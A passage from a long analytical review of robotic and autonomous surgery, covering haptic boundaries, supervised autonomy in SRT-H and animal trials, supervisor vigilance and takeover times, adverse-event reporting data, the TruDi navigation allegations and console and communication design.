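Suppose the stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre, an invented figure. A surgeon who leans on the saw with 30 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water, will push the blade 1.5 millimetres past the edge. If the blade goes too far, the saw switches off.

The boundary protects the patient from a slip of the hand but not from a bad plan, and it is only as accurate as the tracking. If someone knocks a bone tracker out of place, the boundary shifts, just as it does after a registration error. Surgeons can check for this by touching a marked point on the bone with a probe and seeing whether the computer shows the probe at that point. Mako tracks the bones but not the soft tissue around them, so somebody still has to hold ligaments and blood vessels away from the blade.

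The surgeon still does a great deal, including approving the plan, judging how tight the ligaments are and guiding the saw, but other people help to run the robot. Vermeulen and colleagues spent more than 80 hours in one hospital, where they observed 15 Mako operations and interviewed 10 people. *The Choreography of Care*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, calls "temporally delegated responsibility" the most interesting finding. During technical or robotic stages, the surgeon temporarily handed control to the product specialist who supports the robot, but remained accountable for the whole operation.

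This is a sensible division of labour if the specialist knows the software better than the surgeon. It also means the accountable person may have to rely on someone else's account of the robot's state. The study can't show whether this leads to mistakes. It describes a single teaching hospital with its own staffing and unusually small operating rooms.

TSolution One mills the bone by itself, so the surgeon no longer guides the tool either. But the surgeon has approved the plan and knows in advance where the tool should go. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in a talk covered by Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) that testers can judge a machine that follows a fixed plan largely by its precision. If a machine chooses its own next move, he said, they also have to find out how it performs across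 the range of anatomy and situations it may encounter.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

Soft tissue shifts, so a robot operating on it has to choose its movements as it goes. The best-documented system that does this is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, which runs on a da Vinci. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on pig gallbladders outside the body.

The robot did only the middle part of a gallbladder removal. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot finds the artery and puts three clips on it, does the same with the duct, and then cuts each between the clips. The hard work of clearing the surrounding tissue comes earlier, and surgeons try to identify the artery and the duct during that step.

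The team recorded about 17 hours of people performing this task on 34 gallbladders, and trained two neural networks to imitate them. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how the networks work together:

1. Every three seconds, the first network, the planner, receives the five most recent pictures from the endoscope.
2. The planner names the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also decides whether the robot needs to correct a mistake and, if so, picks one of 18 kinds of correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
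3. If a correction is needed, the second network receives that instruction. Otherwise it receives the next step.
4. The second network combines the instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.
5. The robot pauses whenever a person has to load a clip or change a tool.

The instructions are in ordinary language, so a person can correct the robot by speaking to it. A supervisor can also learn from them roughly what the robot is about to do, but not why the planner treats the left tube as the artery or what path the arm will follow.

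The researchers also trained the robot to recover from mistakes. They deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and recorded the corrections. Videos on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot using this training. In one, the clip applier heads for both tubes at once and the planner redirects it to a single tube. In another, the applier overshoots the tube and comes back.

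SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders it was tested on without human intervention. The planner identified the right next step 97% of the time and correctly detected whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it selected the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot probably succeeded anyway because it received a new instruction every three seconds and could reverse a small wrong movement, though it could not have reversed a wrong cut.

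Eight successes are too few to show that a robot is safe. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still get through eight in a row about one time in 20. Long procedures also demand very reliable steps, since

chance of completing the operation = (chance of completing each step)^17

if the steps fail independently. To complete 99% of operations, the robot would need to succeed at 99.94% of steps, which is about one failure in 1,700. The test included 136 steps.

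The researchers also compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon, using tools altered to make the movements without clipping or cutting anything. The robot moved less and more smoothly than the surgeon but was nearly 41% slower. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene. The slow speed was therefore partly a safety measure, since a faster robot would have given its supervisors less time to do so.

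### Operating on living animals

Living tissue bleeds and moves with every breath. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test so far of a robot that learned to operate on live tissue. They attached sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 manual demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They then trained a neural network on the recordings and used it to control two robotic arms operating on four other rabbits.

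The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds. It lifted the appendix with one instrument, closed the other on the tissue and cut through it with electric current. In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward position at the hand-over, and an automatic limit on its joints stopped the robot before it could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications.

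The robot carried out the movements in these operations, but it depended on the surgeon's understanding of the operation. Before each one, the surgeon placed the instruments and compared their positions with those in the recordings. During it, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases it was in: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing. In simulations, replacing the correct phase with the output of similar software reduced the number of successful attempts from 13 of 16 to 4.

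The same study shows why such robots are hard to assess. In one series, the designs that reproduced the recorded movements more accurately were less safe in a simulator. As the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of attempts in which an instrument strained too hard against its port rose from 6% to 69%. A hospital that compared only the errors would choose the least safe design. The simulator was also an imperfect guide, because the chosen design strained too hard in 19% of simulated attempts but never in the rabbits.

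Other groups have reported successes with less detail:

- CUHK, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, says that its system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal.
- Firstpost reports that Toumai, a robot made by Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, clamped and cut the duct during an operation on a live pig in December 2025. It completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself on the rest.
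- ARISE, a Chinese robot for eye surgery, injected the retina and its veins successfully in every trial on pig eyes and live animals. Quast, in *No Hands on Deck*, an article for a patent-law firm, reports that its positioning errors were 80% smaller than those of people working by hand and 55% smaller than with teleoperation.

Quast found no peer-reviewed paper on the Toumai operation, and MedBot said the system needed further testing and was not approved for use on people. Health Data Management reported that Unberath showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig.

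*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs in which human-shaped robots held the instruments. Surgeons controlled the robots throughout, so they faced the awareness problems of teleoperation rather than those of supervising an autonomous machine. UC San Diego, where the operations took place, says the team had to recalibrate the robots several times.

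### What happens to the person who watches

Psychologists began studying people who supervise machines during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals late in their shifts. Norman Mackworth investigated this for the Royal Air Force by having people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. He reported in 1948 that they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

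A machine's reliability can make its failures harder to notice. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simple flight simulator while an automatic system managed the engines. People whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than people whose system was erratic. Participants did much better when watching the engines was their only task. This suggests that a surgeon who only watches the robot may notice more of its failures than one who is also teaching a resident or discussing blood loss with the anaesthetist.

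A surgeon who watches the robot closely may still not understand what it is doing. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with a computer's help and then made the computer fail. Those who had left the decisions to the computer took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. A surgeon might similarly have seen every movement the robot made without working out why the tissue now lies where it does, or what the robot was about to do with it.

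Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind in 2014. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people worse at dealing with failures. This effect grew mainly when the machine went from supplying information, as an anatomical overlay does, to selecting actions, as SRT-H does.

Bainbridge's point about takeovers applies here too, since a robot that copes with ordinary gallbladders will need help with the inflamed or bleeding ones.

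### Stopping the robot and taking over

Taking over from a robot takes much longer than stopping it, because the surgeon has to understand the situation well enough to continue, rather than only see that something is wrong. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers typically needed four to six seconds, and the slowest needed more than 20.

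A surgeon usually has an advantage over a driver, because a robot can hold still while the surgeon thinks and a car on a motorway can't. This doesn't help if the damage comes before the stop. The distance an instrument travels in the meantime is

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Yee and colleagues limited their robot to 50 millimetres a second. At that speed, an instrument would travel 50 millimetres during a one-second delay, enough to cross much of the surgical field. At a tenth of the speed, it would travel 5 millimetres.

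Speed matters less once the instrument has closed on the tissue, because the current does the damage. In the three rabbits, the robot applied current for between 3.0 and 4.6 seconds. A surgeon with a finger on the switch could interrupt the current, but one who took as long to respond as a typical driver would often be too late. Mackworth's findings are less of a concern here, since few people lose concentration within 15 seconds. If a robot operated for an hour, both slow responses and lost concentration would be problems.

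Automatic safeguards can react faster than a person. The rabbit robot could apply current only if it had issued the command twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed and the operator had enabled it. It would also have stopped if an instrument had shifted more than 5 millimetres away from its port. Under the robot's control this distance never exceeded 0.84 millimetres, and every reading above 5 millimetres that day came while a person was teleoperating the arms.

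These safeguards check the state of the machine. They cannot detect whether the jaws have closed on the appendix or on the bowel next to it, so the surgeon still has to recognise the wrong tissue. Doing so requires an up-to-date understanding of the operation, which supervisors tend to lose.

### What the surgical experiments measured

Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon by doing a task of their own. About 70% of the studies were on moving the camera. The results were mostly favourable:

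| Task given to the robot | Reported result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruments with the camera | Instruments spent less time out of view, and the procedure took about as long | Tissue outside the body |
| Choosing the camera view to suit the stage of the task | Task time fell by about 25% (10 participants) | Physical model |
| Sucking up blood | Lower workload, and less use of the clutch | Physical model |
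| Handling the needle during suturing | Suturing time fell by 20% | Physical model |
| Cutting with current while a person held the tissue | Every attempt succeeded, with fewer collisions | Computer simulation |

The camera result is encouraging because the surgeons Randell's group observed repeatedly lost sight of their instruments outside the camera's view. Surgeons using these robots also still operate with both hands, so they have less opportunity to lose track of the operation than someone who only watches.

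But the experiments mainly show what happens when the robot works. The review describes 19 studies with teleoperated robots and lists results for time, workload, accuracy and user satisfaction, but none for how quickly or how well surgeons took over after the robot failed. None of the 32 studies involved a live patient or animal. Colan and colleagues excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers did not report on human factors.

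They also excluded 14 papers on shared control, in which the person and the robot do the same task together, as a surgeon does with Mako. Shared control should reduce the takeover problem because the surgeon never fully gives up control, but the surgeon and the robot can then work against each other.

A takeover experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could have surgeons supervise a robot on a simulator, program it to head for the wrong duct in one operation out of 20, and record how far it got before the surgeon stopped it. They could compare surgeons who only watched with surgeons who had to confirm each phase, as in the rabbit study. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, estimates of how well surgeons would cope rest largely on studies of drivers, pilots and people in laboratories.

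### Would supervised autonomy make surgery safer and more available?

Krieger's case for supervised autonomy is mainly about workload. The population is ageing, and Krieger expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years. A surgeon tired late in the day could let the robot do part of an operation and step in if necessary. The robot may also do some things better, such as holding a needle steady inside an eye. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, says that early demonstrations of robots sewing soft tissue under supervision matched or surpassed experts on precision and consistency. The review treats it as settled that autonomy can be useful and safe, and says the remaining question is where.

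The world also needs about 143 million more operations a year than it gets, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). Most of this unmet need is in poorer countries, which also lack anaesthetists, equipment and operating rooms, so robots could meet only part of it.

The time needed for supervision weakens both arguments. If a surgeon has to watch each robot closely, every operation still occupies a surgeon, and for longer if the robot is slow. Autonomy would then spare the surgeon physical effort, but it would not let the same number of surgeons treat more patients. That would require a surgeon to watch several robots at once, or a less qualified person to watch one.

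Suppose a surgeon supervises four robots, and each needs help 5% of the time. When one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the others needs it too is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

so about one request in seven would come while another patient was also waiting. The surgeon would also know less about each operation and take longer to understand what had gone wrong. The arrangement that would do most for access is therefore the one in which the supervisor is least able to intervene.

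Critics of nominal supervision worry about blame as well as safety. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a machine they barely controlled fails. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* raises the concern that AI-made decisions could leave the team unsure who is in charge. Krieger says that the surgeon "can always intervene", but this makes it clearer who is responsible than whether the surgeon will intervene quickly enough.

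The two positions conflict less over some tasks than others. If a robot points the camera the wrong way or lets go of the bowel, the surgeon can usually see the mistake and correct it without harm to the patient. But if the robot is about to cut the wrong duct, a surgeon who is slow to notice can't prevent the injury. Krieger expects suction and tissue-holding to be automated within the next few years, and gallbladder procedures to take considerably longer. That order also suits the supervising surgeon, because the first tasks to be automated are those where a person has time to catch mistakes.

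## How much harm can be traced to these problems?

Robots that cut soft tissue by themselves are still experimental, so almost all the evidence of harm comes from machines that a surgeon controls. The main source is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of incidents in which someone suspects a medical device played a part. Manufacturers and hospitals must report these incidents, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily.

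### What people have reported

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to pick out the reports on surgical robots from 2.9 million MAUDE records for 2000 to 2013, and checked the results by hand for *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. They found 10,624 reports: 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries, 144 deaths and 1,028 events of another or unstated kind. Most malfunctions harmed nobody. In 1,557 reports, for example, a broken or burnt piece of an instrument fell into the patient. The team usually had to stop and look for it, but only 120 of these reports recorded an injury or death.

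Those reports mostly concern early da Vinci models. The newest analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), covers January 2015 to June 2025.

| | 2000–2013 | 2015 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,624 | 66,651 |
| Estimated operations | 1.75 million | 15.9 million |
| Reports per 100,000 operations | 609 | 420 |
| Injuries per 100,000 | 80 | 55 |
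| Deaths per 100,000 | 8.3 | 3.1 |

The two columns probably don't count the same operations, so the lower rates in the newer data may not mean that robotic surgery has become much safer. The 1.75 million operations were all American, while the 15.9 million seems to be a worldwide estimate. Incidents in other countries may be less likely to reach an American database. If so, the newer rates are too low.

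### Why the rates are unreliable

Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. In 2013 the FDA received 938 injury reports on surgical robots, about two-thirds of the 14-year total. Intuitive had changed its reporting practices the year before, and early in 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. But Alemzadeh and colleagues counted injuries and deaths by the date of the operation and found that the rate had stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations since 2007. Many of the reports that arrived in 2013 must therefore have concerned earlier operations.

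ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that doctors and manufacturers often fail to report incidents to the MAUDE database, and that the reports they do send can be unverified and incomplete. In studies by individual hospitals, robots malfunctioned in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate that Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated from MAUDE.

The manufacturer's records suggest an even larger gap for some events. Pham (2025), in *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety*, summarises a conference talk by Marco Paciotti, who analysed Intuitive's data on all 1,835,192 operations with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. The robot displayed at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of them. Teams abandoned 0.07% of the operations and converted 0.05%. That is about 1,300 abandoned operations in one year, whereas Hsieh and Huang's rate implies only about 330 in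 MAUDE over ten and a half years. Teams may have abandoned many of the 1,300 before the first cut, with no harm to report.

Intuitive knows how many operations its robots performed, so its data can be used to calculate rates per operation. The data are much less useful for finding failures of the surgeon's awareness. If a grasper outside the camera's view presses on the bowel while its motors are working normally, the robot has no fault to detect.

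Uneven reporting also makes it hard to compare robots. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which puts all its instruments through a single port, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi, but only about six times the death rate. The SP may well be riskier, or surgeons may use it for harder operations. But even 30 times the average injury rate would be under 2% of operations, lower than the complication rates hospitals usually find when they follow all their patients. Part of the difference may therefore come from fuller reporting of SP injuries.

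Reports on bone-cutting robots have similar gaps. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* covers 140 reports from 2012 to 2025, of which industry submitted 137 and health services only three. National counts of these operations existed for just two financial years, so the researchers couldn't calculate a trend. In the United States, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) covers 546 problems reported between 2017 and 2021, of which 55.7% were hardware failures during the operation. Hardware may be the main problem, but a manufacturer is also more likely to learn about a broken part than about a surgeon who lost track of an instrument.

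A study that follows every patient avoids some of these problems. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* describes 295 operations at two hospitals with a different robot, the Senhance. Staff recorded collisions in 23 operations (7.8%), and the researchers judged that one bladder injury was probably related to the robot. Even in this study, one hospital recorded most of the collisions, perhaps because its teams had more of them or were more careful to record them.

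### Sorting the reports by what the surgeon could not know

A few reports do describe events that fit the forms of opacity in this report. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, an earlier version of the same study, give examples from heart surgery:

| What was hidden | Reported event | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| Cues from the patient and the room | The robot's arms may have collided and pressed on a retractor, though nobody saw it happen (2007) | A 3-centimetre tear in the left atrium |
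| The machine's own state | An arm holding a device that steadies the heart made an unexplained movement (2008) | Damage to the muscle of the left ventricle |
| The machine's own state | The forceps felt stuck, then jumped forward when the surgeon moved the control (2010) | A punctured artery |

They add that vessels have sometimes torn because the surgeon couldn't feel them, which is a harm caused by hidden cues. None of the examples involves hidden reasons for advice.

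It is less clear how much opacity contributed to the last two injuries in the table. The machine seems to have moved when it shouldn't have, and even a fully informed surgeon might have been unable to stop it. Opacity caused harm only if there was some warning of the fault that the surgeon could have acted on.

Robots also stop for reasons that the surgeon can't see. Each joint in the da Vinci's arms has two sensors that measure its angle. If their readings differ by more than a set amount, the robot stops and displays an error code, because it can no longer reliably measure the arm's position. Codes for this fault appeared 213 times in the reports. Stopping is the safe response, but the surgeon then has to find out, with the patient under anaesthetic, whether a restart will solve the problem.

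System errors of all kinds accounted for 536 reports. Surgical teams switched to another technique in 330 of these cases and rescheduled the operation in 133. Twenty-three of the reports recorded an injury and one recorded a death. Unexplained stops therefore seem to cause a lot of disruption but comparatively few direct injuries.

Most reports contain too little information to sort in this way. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the injury and death reports up to 2012 and noted the causes that people had given:

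| Cause given | Deaths (86) | Injuries (410) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the surgeon or staff | 6 | 29 |
| Device malfunction | Not listed separately | 254 |
| Risks of surgery or the patient's health | 53 | 16 |
| Other causes, such as poor positioning or burns | Not listed separately | 34 |
| No cause given | 27 | 77 |

A failure of awareness would most naturally count as a mistake by the surgeon or staff, a category that accounts for only 35 of the 496 reports. Even those reports wouldn't necessarily show what the surgeon could see or feel. Alemzadeh and colleagues also warn that people are less likely to report human errors than device failures to MAUDE. The number of injuries due to opacity could therefore be higher or lower than 35.

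Software can sort adverse event reports faster, but it can't add facts the reports leave out. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* describes a program, developed from 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, that separates harmful events from harmless ones. In one of the harmful events, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. In Endsley's terms, this was a failure of comprehension. The short description doesn't show whether the camera's view or the lack of touch contributed, or whether the surgeon would have made the same mistake in open surgery.

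Some incidents also have several causes. In one that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined closely, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that a restart couldn't clear. The surgeon decided to continue with a hand-held camera instead of converting. The operation took very long, gas escaped from the patient's body, and the patient was injured. The researchers thought that the failed part, poor training in handling such faults and possibly the surgeon's decision had contributed.

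Harm that nobody notices during an operation is even harder to trace. Of the 86 deaths, 64 happened after the operation, mainly because of infection, heavy bleeding or existing health problems. Some of the infections could have started with an injury outside the camera's view. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* lists an American case in which a woman died of sepsis after a robotic hysterectomy because nobody had noticed a hole in her bowel. The court awarded about $5 million. Surgeons miss such injuries in keyhole surgery without a robot too, so the case doesn't show that the console was to blame.

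The same review found 61 American malpractice cases involving robotic surgery between 2006 and 2021. Defendants won 77.8% of the verdicts in the second half of that period. Most claims concerned human error rather than a faulty device, but courts decide whether somebody was negligent, which doesn't establish whether the surgeon could see what the robot was doing. Settlements provide even less evidence of this. In one, a patient received $700,000 after a robotic arm allegedly moved by itself and cut the liver.

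### The TruDi sinus navigation system

The most serious allegations about AI in surgery concern a navigation device rather than a robot. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

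In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports from before and after this change. In about three years without AI, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the cases allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Spinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another operation the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

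Two patients had strokes after the same surgeon allegedly damaged a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, during their operations in June 2022 and May 2023. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed no awareness of being near the artery. If that is right, the surgeon had a serious loss of situation awareness while standing beside the patient. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters couldn't verify the lawsuits' allegations.

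Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when an adverse event happened. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

Integra is right that the reports can prove little. They rose from roughly three a year to 25, or about ninefold, but Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi in each period. If use also grew ninefold, the number of reports per operation didn't change. Publicity and lawsuits can prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident.

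It is also unclear which part of TruDi could have failed. An error in matching the patient's head to the scan, like the registration errors in bone-cutting robots, would make the system show the instrument in the wrong place even if the AI worked perfectly. An AI error would more likely be a mislabelled structure or an unsafe path. Investigators would need the system's logs, the scan and a record of what was on the screen to tell these errors apart, but much of the evidence in the lawsuits is under court protection.

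None of this shows that TruDi is safe, however. A ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, and if the reports can't establish a cause, as Integra argues, they also can't rule one out.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that the device had missed only one such event.

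A device can also have serious problems without any reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, most of them for radiology. Companies had recalled 43 of these by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching incident report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. The most common type of problem among the recalled devices was in how people used them (12 devices), followed by software faults (11). In surgery, either type can harm a patient just as badly, because a surgeon may misunderstand a correct display or trust a wrong one.

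### How patients do on average

Comparing the results of robotic surgery with those of other kinds of surgery avoids having to decide what caused each injury. If opacity often led to serious harm, patients who had robotic surgery should do worse, unless the robot's advantages made up for it.

Patients mostly do as well or better with robotic surgery than with other methods. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* gives complication rates for prostate removal of 7.8% with the robot, 11.1% in keyhole surgery and 17.9% in open surgery. However, surgeons may choose different methods for different patients, so randomised trials are more trustworthy. Such trials have compared robotic with open prostate removal in Australia (Yaxley and colleagues, 2016), robotic with open bladder removal in Britain (the iROC trial; Catto and colleagues, 2022), and robotic with keyhole surgery for rectal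 cancer in China (the REAL trial).

| Operation | Outcome | Robotic | Keyhole | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal (Yaxley and colleagues) | Complications after surgery | 4% | – | 9% |
| Bladder removal (iROC) | Wound complications | 5.6% | – | 16.0% |
| Bladder removal (iROC) | Blood clots | 1.9% | – | 8.3% |
| Rectal cancer (REAL) | Complications during surgery | 5.5% | 8.7% | – |
| Rectal cancer (REAL) | Complications within 30 days | 16.2% | 23.1% | – |

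The difference in the Australian trial fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Much of the robot's advantage over open surgery probably comes from smaller cuts, which keyhole surgeons also make, so REAL is the better test of the robot itself. Its result for complications during surgery is especially relevant because these would include unseen collisions and torn vessels. But REAL favoured the robot more than the pooled studies of rectal surgery did, in which complications were about equally common with either method.

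Robotic surgery does worse than keyhole surgery on at least one measure. The medicolegal review reports that the wound at the top of the vagina reopens after about 1.6% of robotic hysterectomies, compared with 0.64% to 1.35% of keyhole ones. The review links this complication to how surgeons make the cut and use heat, rather than to any information they lack at the console.

Surgeons can also be wrong about an operation that seems to be going well. In the LACC trial (2018), women with early cervical cancer had either open surgery or minimally invasive surgery, which was robotic in about one in six cases. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open surgery group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 86.0% of the minimally invasive group. No surgeon could have seen this difference during an operation. The trial shows the risk of judging a technique by its early results. It isn't evidence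 against robots in particular, because most of the minimally invasive operations were not robotic.

### How good averages can coexist with rare failures

If surgeons removed 10,000 prostates and the review's complication rates reflected a real effect of the robot, about 1,110 patients would have complications after keyhole surgery and 780 after robotic surgery. Suppose 10 of the 780 were injured because nobody told the surgeon about a collision or falling blood pressure, and would have been fine in keyhole surgery. Overall, 330 fewer patients would still have complications with the robot, so a hospital could reasonably prefer it, even though better communication might have prevented those ten injuries.

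A trial would probably not detect those ten. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such injury among REAL's 586 robotic patients is

0.999^586 ≈ 56%

so the trial would more likely than not have missed the problem entirely. Even if researchers had looked for these injuries and found none, the true rate could be as high as about one in 200. And if one did happen, the trial would probably record it as a bleed or a bowel injury, with no note of what the surgeon had known.

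Trials may also take place in unusually good conditions, because the hospitals that join them tend to have established robotic programmes where staff know one another. Trial results are therefore weak evidence about operations like the one in which the urologist's patient died, with a locum as anaesthetist.

### How experience changes the comparison

A surgeon's early patients face higher risks. Estimates in the medicolegal review suggest it takes 150 to 250 robotic prostate removals to become proficient, and some authorities say mastery takes over 800. Mastering robotic hysterectomy is estimated to take about 91 operations. At 50 operations a year, a urologist would become proficient in three to five years and reach 800 operations in 16 years. Injuries to major blood vessels, which occur in about 1% to 2% of robotic prostate removals, are concentrated in a surgeon's first 50.

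Surgeons' experience with the robot can bias a comparison in either direction. Inexperience may have counted against the robot in ROLARR, whereas a trial that admits only expert robotic surgeons can make it look better than it would be in ordinary hospitals. In an invented example, if robotic surgeons had a complication rate of 14% while learning and 7% afterwards, the trial's rate would be 7%. If learners did half of the operations in ordinary hospitals, the rate there would be 10.5%, and most of the advantage over the review's 11.1% for keyhole surgery would disappear.

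The early complications can't all be due to opacity. Surgeons new to the robot have less control of the instruments, take longer and choose the wrong moment to convert to open surgery, and they would have some of these problems with any new technique. They are also still learning to judge force by eye and to keep track of instruments outside the camera's view. Complication rates reflect all of these difficulties together, so a falling rate doesn't show which skill improved.

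Experience probably helps least with the rarest failures. A surgeon who pulls too hard on a suture sees it snap and can adjust the next time. But a surgeon may do hundreds of operations without a patient's heart stopping, and so never learn whether the team would speak up in time.

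## Which designs keep the surgeon informed and in control?

Engineers have worked hard to restore the surgeon's sense of touch, but the surgeons Randell and colleagues interviewed were more concerned about losing awareness of what was happening in the operating room. The researchers concluded that hospitals should train whole teams together, or use a dedicated robotic team, and teach staff that keeping the surgeon informed is part of their job.

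Cheatle and colleagues called for "sensory-aware design". They argued that a robot should support all the senses together, because adding force feedback to a hand control wouldn't restore everything a surgeon learns by touching a patient. They also wanted designers to consider everyone who uses the robot, including the nurses who push the heavy patient cart across the room, which can't detect what is around it. They offered these ideas as rough starting points and did not build anything.

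Other proposals are more specific, though researchers have tried few of them in real operations.

### Seeing and hearing the room

The cheapest proposal is to move the console. Staff told Randell and colleagues that a surgeon who looks up should have a direct view of the patient and the assistant. The researchers later called for experiments in working operating rooms to compare different positions for the console and the team, but nobody seems to have published one. Space may limit where the console can go in some rooms, since Catchpole and colleagues point out that the robot, one or two consoles and their cables have to fit around the table, the door and the power sockets.

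A clear line of sight helps only when the surgeon looks up. On an open console, such as that of Medtronic's Hugo robot, the surgeon wears 3D glasses and watches a screen instead of leaning into a viewer. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, a review for the surgical society SAGES, says that this can improve communication with the team, although moving the head may make the surgeon less efficient. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* suggests that an open console may also help surgeons notice sooner that a patient is deteriorating. But it also exposes them to more distractions, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

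Tsafrir, Janosek-Albright and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a wireless audio system on communication*, studied 137 robotic operations in Michigan, the first 68 without wireless headsets and the next 69 with them. The headsets weighed 23 grams and covered one ear. After each operation, team members rated 14 statements from 1 to 10. The average total rose from 101.4 without headsets to 113.0 with them.

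The ratings that rose most with headsets were for hearing clearly (7.2 to 9.0) and not having to repeat oneself (5.9 to 7.6), as expected if headsets made speech easier to hear. But all 14 ratings improved, including those for morale and tiredness, so some of the gain may have been enthusiasm for a new device. Operations took about as long with headsets as without. There were five postoperative complications with headsets and six without, too few to show whether headsets make patients safer.

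*Wireless In-Ear Communication for Total Joint Arthroplasty* reports a randomised simulation with 15 participants that tested hearing more directly. People using an in-ear system identified significantly more phrases correctly. Joint replacement involves loud power tools and protective suits with fans, so the benefit may be smaller in robotic surgery.

A display of the patient's pulse and blood pressure inside the viewer might have helped the urologist whose patient died, because it doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. A headset would not have helped, since the anaesthetist said nothing. The display would be technically easy to add, because the da Vinci can already show a second picture, such as an ultrasound scan, beside the camera's view. However, no published trial seems to have measured whether such a display helps surgeons notice deterioration sooner.

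Adding information to the view can also make surgeons miss other things. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Benjamin Dixon and colleagues (2013) had 32 surgeons steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Fifteen of them saw outlines of the anatomy on top of the camera's picture. The researchers had placed a serious complication and a stray screw in view near the target. Twelve of the 17 surgeons without the outlines noticed at least one of these, but only one of the 15 with them did, even though the outlines made surgeons more accurate at reaching the target.

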